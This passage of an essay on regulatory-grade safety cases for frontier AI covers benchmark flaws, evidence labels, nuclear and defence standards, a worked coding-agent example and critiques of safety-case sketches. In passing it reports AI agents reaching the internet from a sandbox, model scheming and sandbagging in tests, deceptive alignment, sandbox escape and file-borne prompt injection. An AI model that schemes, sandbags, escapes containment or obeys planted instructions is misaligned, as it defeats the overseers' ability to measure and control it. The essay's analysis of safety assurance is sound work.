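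The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Such recall tends to raise scores and unfair tests lower them, but OpenAI did not calculate the combined effect. A model that solved every fair task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score at most 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so small differences between leading models meant little. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed".

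The faults matter for safety because OpenAI had used the benchmark to track how well its models could act autonomously. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which could wrongly support an inability argument. The benchmark's hardest subset has 45 tasks, as does the public programming test that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to show the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. If the two sets are the same, unfair tests may have caused some of the model's failures.

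### How a cautious review became an alarm

Retelling can also exaggerate danger. *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*, an apparently machine-written news page from FoxxeLabs, presents METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 as cause for alarm.

| | METR's summary | The FoxxeLabs page |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | Risk "very low but not negligible" | "Major Safety Issues Found" |
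| Misconduct | "Low-severity" cases that Anthropic's assessment missed | Three "major safety issues", including support for chemical weapons development |
| Sources | METR's review of one report | Several unrelated findings, with METR as the only source listed at the end |

None of the page's three "major" issues appears in METR's summary. The page quotes METR's low risk rating, but only in its second paragraph. It then adds METR's separate research on how long a task AI agents can complete, and another team's work on safety datasets. A chatbot relying on this page could easily attribute all of it to METR's review.

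The opposite distortion would be just as easy. A headline such as "Independent review confirms Claude is safe" would leave out both the remaining risk and METR's criticism of the argument.

### Labelling a claim by its support

Writers could prevent many of these errors by stating what kind of support a claim has. *Micropublications* proposes a format for biomedical research that links each claim to the data and methods behind it, partly in response to the distortions Greenberg found. Five labels would cover most AI safety claims.

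| Label | Meaning | On the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The developer has made the claim without publishing evidence | The owner says the brake is sound |
| Evidence published | Outsiders can read the evidence | She posts the test record in the lobby |
| Evidence reviewed | Someone independent has examined it | An outside engineer reads the record |
| Result reproduced | Someone independent has repeated the work and got the same result | The engineer loads the car with 788 kg and the brake holds |
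| Accepted by an authority | A body with the power to refuse has relied on the claim | The inspectorate allows the lift to open |

A claim may have several labels, and a later label doesn't make up for a missing earlier one. For example, the Ministry of Defence accepted the Nimrod safety case although its adviser had not read the reports supporting the case. Each label should also include who checked the claim, when, on which version and with what result, because a reviewer may have disagreed with the claim.

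*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) recommends scoring a document's quality separately from confidence in its evidence, because a clear, well-organised report may depend on data that outsiders cannot see. The labels describe only the evidence, so polish does not earn a report a better label.

When OpenAI stated in 2024 that the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were "non-problematic", it also released its annotators' judgements as evidence. In a partial review in 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that a small share of the tasks were faulty. In 2026, OpenAI's own audit contradicted its original statement. The current label should therefore be "evidence published and reviewed, then contradicted by the developer's audit in February 2026".

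Anthropic has published only part of the evidence for its rating of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, because the public version of its report is redacted. METR reviewed the unredacted version, but such a review does not reproduce the company's experiments. No authority has granted a permission based on the rating. A journalist could report the essentials in one sentence: "Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, and METR, which reviewed the evidence in March 2026, agreed but found several supporting claims weak."

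## What a regulatory-grade safety case should contain

A regulator can accept a safety claim only if the developer submits a document that the regulator can assess and, if necessary, reject. Industries with licensing regimes have set out what such a document should contain, often after accidents. Their standards deal with reactors, weapons and conventional software, but they cover most of the gaps in the safety cases described so far.

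### Three existing standards

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, gives the fullest account. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (2026), replaced *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) without fundamentally changing what ONR expects. It mainly adds that authors should disclose where they used AI in preparing the case. ONR prescribes no format or notation, but inspectors look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

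The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the eighth issue of Defence Standard 00-056, sets requirements for contractors. AI researchers borrowed their definition of a safety case from an earlier issue. In the 2023 issue, the ministry changed every "should" to "shall" to avoid ambiguity in contracts, although a contract may still leave out requirements that do not apply.

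The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, which TÜV SÜD used in its audit of Waymo, covers assurance cases. These include safety cases and similar arguments about other properties, such as security. The standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), requires an assurance case to provide a "convincing and sound argument". An argument is sound only if its conclusion follows from its premises and all the premises are true. However, the standard sets no quality requirements for the contents of an assurance case.

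The table combines these standards with the failures described earlier. Some of the examples are public claims or tests, not full safety cases.

| What the case should contain | What an established standard asks for | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and the operating context | A scope tied to the permission sought (ONR) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: reviewers could not tell whether the case supported a decision |
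| The exact version, tools and safeguards | A defined build state and change control (Ministry of Defence) | Waymo: the crash record combines all software versions |
| A defined harm and an acceptable level | Risk to life that is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (Ministry of Defence) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: DeepMind did not define "severe harm" |
| A hazard analysis | A systematic search for faults, with their likelihood and consequences (ONR) | Nimrod: BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open |
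| An argument with stated warrants | Steps that derive each claim from premises in a stated context (ISO/IEC/IEEE) | Anthropic, February 2026: no explicit argument that AI research is an early indicator for other fields |
| Evidence with methods, raw results, failures and uncertainty | Verifiable evidence and a balanced account of weaknesses (ONR) | Amazon's "up to 99%": no explanation of what the figure measured |
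| A register of assumptions, defeaters and residual risk | The key assumptions and how much the case depends on them (ONR) | OpenAI's sandbox: tests continued after a team had seen agents reach the internet |
| Evidence about the developer's processes | Management, staffing, training and safety culture (ONR) | Anthropic's bioweapon filters: they did not cover contractors' chats for about 11 months |
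| Independent review, with key results reproduced | An independent safety audit (Ministry of Defence) | Aurora: the company closed its own case, and no authority had to approve it |
| Conditions that end the case's validity | Stated limits of validity and regular review (ONR) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about four months, with no events that would end it sooner |
| A named person who answers for it | An accountable person who judges the risk (Ministry of Defence) | Nimrod: the project team and its adviser signed without reading the reports properly |

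### The permission, the system and the harm

ONR's 2022 guide warns inspectors about documents that contain arguments and evidence but no clear top-level claims. It may not be appropriate to assess such a case until the operator supplies the claims. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule and send back a system card that reports hundreds of test results without explaining what they are supposed to show.

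Defence projects often have two safety cases. The officials who buy equipment rely on one, and the people who operate it may write another to cover whatever is different in their setting. This division would suit general-purpose AI models. The developer's case could cover the model and its standard safeguards, and a hospital that connects the model to patient records could write its own case to cover everything the developer's leaves out.

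The case must also define how much risk is acceptable. British law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the Ministry of Defence explains what this means at different levels of risk. If the risk to society is broadly acceptable and no group or individual faces a relatively high risk, following good practice is enough. If the risk is higher but tolerable, the organisation must add further measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. If the risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce it whatever the cost. When Anthropic calls a risk "very low but not negligible", readers cannot tell which of these levels it means.

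ONR also expects the operator to document every option it considered for reducing the risk and justify its choice. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it ran its July 2026 hacking tests without the safeguards it uses in its commercial products.

Catastrophic risks are harder to fit into this scheme. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that risk normally combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so even a tiny chance of human extinction could count as an infinite risk. They think ALARP eases the problem, because a developer could accept the risk once the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the authority would have to limit the probability directly, as Buhl and colleagues did with their example limit of one in ten million per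 year.

### Hazards, reasoning and assumptions

For each fault that could start an accident, nuclear operators typically record how often it is likely to occur, what would happen without protection, which safety function has to work, and which equipment or person performs it. A coding agent's developer could do the same for a file containing hidden instructions to send passwords to a stranger. The developer might record that the agent will encounter such a file several times a year, that this could expose customers' data, and that a firewall must block unknown addresses. The record would make clear that safety depends on the firewall, which somebody could then test.

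Hazards can also fall between a developer's categories. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind assesses misuse and misalignment separately, which leaves out cases where a person misuses a misaligned model. They also describe harm that develops across two generations of models, which an analysis of a single model would miss. The current model weakens the company's defences, perhaps only because staff rely on it too much, and its successor exploits the weakness.

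According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, uncertainty can enter through the inference from one claim to another, the context, or the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research had problems with all three. Anthropic inferred "low risk" from "no full automation", assumed only modest improvements to the model's tools, and relied on coarse survey answers.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list ten assumptions behind safety arguments based on tests. Three concern the model that the developer tested:

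- The testers have considered every relevant way it could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- The testers have drawn out its full abilities.

The other seven assumptions matter when a developer uses the results to predict what later models will do. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and are not safety engineers, want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and want outside experts to review the justifications. Under their proposal, a developer that could not justify its assumptions would have to halt development.

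A list of assumptions is more useful if it also records which claims depend on each one, who last checked it and when. ONR wants potential weaknesses to be clearly visible, for example in the summary, along with any measures that could address them. Its 2026 guide lists symptoms of a poor case, including a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties. Another symptom is deferring easy fixes to a plan without firm dates.

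### The people behind the case

A safety case fails if staff do not do what it assumes. ONR expects the case to identify everything needed to keep it true, such as operating limits, maintenance and training, so that inspectors can check each item at the plant. Anthropic could have listed every system where its bioweapon filters had to run and then checked the list regularly.

ONR's guidance on AI is particularly relevant when an AI developer uses its own model to write the safety case or analyse the test results. If the safety case is about that same model, the model can influence the evidence about itself. The developer should therefore disclose what the model did and have people check it.

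International nuclear standards, as ONR summarises them, call for independent verification of the operator's safety assessment. For an AI model, the reviewer should also repeat the most important tests rather than only read the developer's report, because a small change to the prompt can alter a model's score.

ONR would not normally accept more than ten years between full reviews of a nuclear safety case. For AI, events are better triggers for review than dates. The case might lapse when the model gets a new tool or a new group of users, or when a measurement that UL 4600 calls a safety performance indicator crosses a limit. A nuclear operator that cannot justify running until the next review needs a strategy for shutting down safely. An AI developer would also need a plan for withdrawing a model that customers depend on.

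Contractors can do much of the work on a defence safety case, but under the Ministry of Defence standard only "accountable persons" can judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In the nuclear industry, legal responsibility stays with the operator even if it appoints an internal owner for the case. At an AI company, the person named as accountable needs the power to stop the release, because otherwise they would only be signing a decision that others had made.

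### Rewriting "our coding agent is verified safe"

An authority cannot assess this sentence because it does not identify the agent, define "safe" or specify the comparison. An authority could review a claim such as the following, in which all the details are invented.

> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, version 4.2 of our coding agent will work on Company X's billing software in a sandbox without internet access. It can propose changes but cannot install them. An engineer must approve each change, and the company installs it in stages and can reverse it. Under these conditions, there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the agent's changes will cause a serious incident during these six months. A serious incident is an outage of more than one hour or the exposure of any customer's data. The claim lapses if anyone changes the model, its tools or its permissions, or once the agent has proposed 10,000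 changes. Jane Smith, head of engineering, is responsible for this claim.

With 10,000 changes, a 1 in 100 chance means about one serious incident per million changes. By the 3/n rule from the driverless-car calculations, the developer would need 3 million trial changes without an incident to show this directly. It could argue from three barriers instead:

- The agent proposes a dangerous change at most once in 1,000 times. The evidence is 3,000 realistic tasks in which it never did.
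- Engineers approve at most one dangerous change in 20. The evidence is that they caught all 60 that testers had hidden among ordinary ones.
- Staged installation lets through at most one in 50 of the dangerous changes that engineers approve. The evidence is that it stopped all 150 that testers tried.

Multiplying the three limits gives 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50, or one in a million.

This works only if staged installation stops the changes that engineers miss as reliably as it stops other changes. A fault that stays dormant for a month might get past both the engineer and staged installation. If staged installation stopped none of the changes that engineers had missed, the expected number of incidents would be 0.5, which means a 39 per cent chance of at least one. The testers should therefore test staged installation with faults that engineers find hard to spot.

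The developer would also need to supply:

- a record of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, so that a reviewer can confirm that the testers used the same system
- a hazard log that covers accidents, misuse, hostile instructions hidden in files, and deliberate sabotage by the model
- complete test records, including failed and discarded runs, and the checks for sandbagging and evaluation awareness
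- the results of attempts to escape the sandbox, and a check for live connections before each use
- evidence that engineers still review changes carefully after months of routine approvals
- an outside reviewer's report, with repeated tests and any unresolved objections
- Smith's signed acceptance of the remaining risk, with her reasons for rejecting further measures.

Another customer would need to show that its engineers and installation process were as good, or accept a different limit. The developer could reuse the evidence about the agent only if the new tasks were similar enough.

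### How confidence combines

Each of the three limits in the coding example has a confidence level of 95 per cent, and the conclusion depends on all three. A longer argument might need ten independent premises. If each holds with 95 per cent probability, the probability that they all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each premise would need a probability of about 99.5 per cent.

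This does not mean that the chance of an accident is 40 per cent, because a system may be safe even if part of the argument is wrong, as METR concluded about Anthropic's rating of automated research. But an authority could no longer rely on that argument to show that the system is safe.

The premises of a safety case are seldom independent. The same team may have designed all the tests, and a sandbagging model can distort every result. Suppose there are ten premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true. If they are all true or all false together, the probability that they all hold is 95 per cent. If no two can be false at the same time, it is 50 per cent, because the ten 5 per cent chances of failure add up. An author who doesn't know how the premises are connected can say only that the probability is between 50 and 95 per cent.

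It is also unclear where the 95 per cent for each premise should come from. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, a 2017 paper by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, reviewed methods for calculating such confidence. Supporters had usually offered an example with a plausible result, without testing the methods in experiments or on past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

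A formula for combining confidence in separate premises can mislead. Suppose an author is 99 per cent confident in nine premises and has no support for an essential tenth. Averaging the ten figures gives 89 per cent, although the argument fails without the tenth premise. Multiplying them gives zero, which is more sensible, but the result also depends on how finely the author divides the premises. An author who splits one premise into five and gives each 95 per cent gets a lower result than one who gives the whole premise 95 per cent, even if their evidence is the same.

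Barrett and colleagues report that the two reviewers who rated the strength of DeepMind's evidence did not find the ratings themselves directly useful. They valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles. An authority should likewise treat an overall percentage as a summary of the author's opinion and look for the weakest premise.

### The 2026 criticism of safety case "sketches"

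Since 2024, researchers at AISI and elsewhere have published sketches and templates of safety cases for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that many of these borrow the idea from older industries but leave out much of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to those industries, and that justification does not hold if they do not adopt the industries' techniques.

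Their main objection is that the sketches concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and treat the model as safe because the developer has found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many checks. OpenAI's experience supports this objection, since its agents first reached the internet during training, before any decision about release.

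Feakins and colleagues also criticise the arguments in safety cases. AISI's template on cyberattacks includes a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, followed by evidence with no explanation of how it supports the claim. Other researchers consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard when the likely damage is smaller, or who decides. Another paper suggests that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite, because a more dangerous and opaque model needs a more careful organisation around it.

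Some of this is unfair to documents presented as incomplete, such as AISI's template. Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, which covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developer's, and help with weapons of mass destruction. It follows both hazards through development, release and later use, but relies on published research instead of records from a particular model. It shows where the evidence would go, but not whether a developer could supply it.

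OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. To make an informed decision, however, the developer would need to know how often the model schemes in actual use and how much damage that scheming could do, and the test percentages do not measure either.

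### What a safety case would cost

Haddon-Cave complained about military safety cases that cost far more than the risks justified, and ONR's 2026 guide repeats his warning. Habli and colleagues expect more detail for systems that are more critical, novel and uncertain. A model that can break into computer networks would need far more detail than a chatbot that recommends films.

Reviewing DeepMind's safety case took four person-months, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at even the lowest AI Assurance Level would cost $300,000 or more. Writing the case would cost extra, though a careful developer would do much of the testing anyway.

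Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. In ONR's example of a ten-year review at a high-hazard nuclear site, the operator finishes its plan two years before submission. ONR reports its findings about nine months after submission and gives its decision after a year. AI companies replace their models much faster. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview while METR was still reviewing part of the previous Risk Report.

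Developers could save time by reusing part of a safety case across models. ONR suggests that a company with several nuclear sites could review its organisation once and refer to that review at each site, after checking that the site follows company policy. It also lets operators spread reviews over the ten years. An AI developer could keep one continuously updated case for its security, monitoring and management, and write a shorter one for each model. Reviewers would then have to confirm that the shared case still held for the new model, which it might not if, for instance, the model could escape a sandbox that had held its predecessor.

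### Whether AI developers can meet this standard

Some critics, including Barrett and colleagues, doubt that behavioural tests alone could support a high-stakes permission. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people, because they can study the model without its safety training and so draw out more of its abilities than criminals could through the public version. For harm by a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that the test tasks are valid or that the testers have found the model's full abilities.

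Others consider safety cases useful before they are complete. Irving planned AISI's sketches partly to identify missing evidence. In the nuclear industry, a safety case at the early design stage consists mostly of principles and intentions, and the operator adds detailed evidence at each later stage. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing safety cases makes people think less clearly. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

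The nuclear precedent only partly supports improving a safety case gradually. An early design case lets engineers continue designing a plant that contains no radioactive material, and ONR expects each hazard to be controlled before the risk exists. But an AI model may already be dangerous during training, when its safety case is still only an outline.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the permission it requests. Barrett and colleagues judge how critical a system is by the severity of the possible harm, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how well people can control it. Company X's coding agent is fairly low-risk on all three measures, because it works on one product and engineers can reverse its changes. Tests and barriers could plausibly support permission for that agent now, but not for letting a highly capable model run a company's AI research with little supervision,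 or for releasing its weights publicly, since the developer could never recall the copies. An authority should refuse such requests until there is better evidence, or grant a narrower permission.

Small permissions may make large ones harder to refuse. After a year without incidents, the developer will cite its record and ask for more freedom. Before granting the first permission, the authority should therefore decide what evidence it will require for the next. Otherwise it may repeat the mistake of those who assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.
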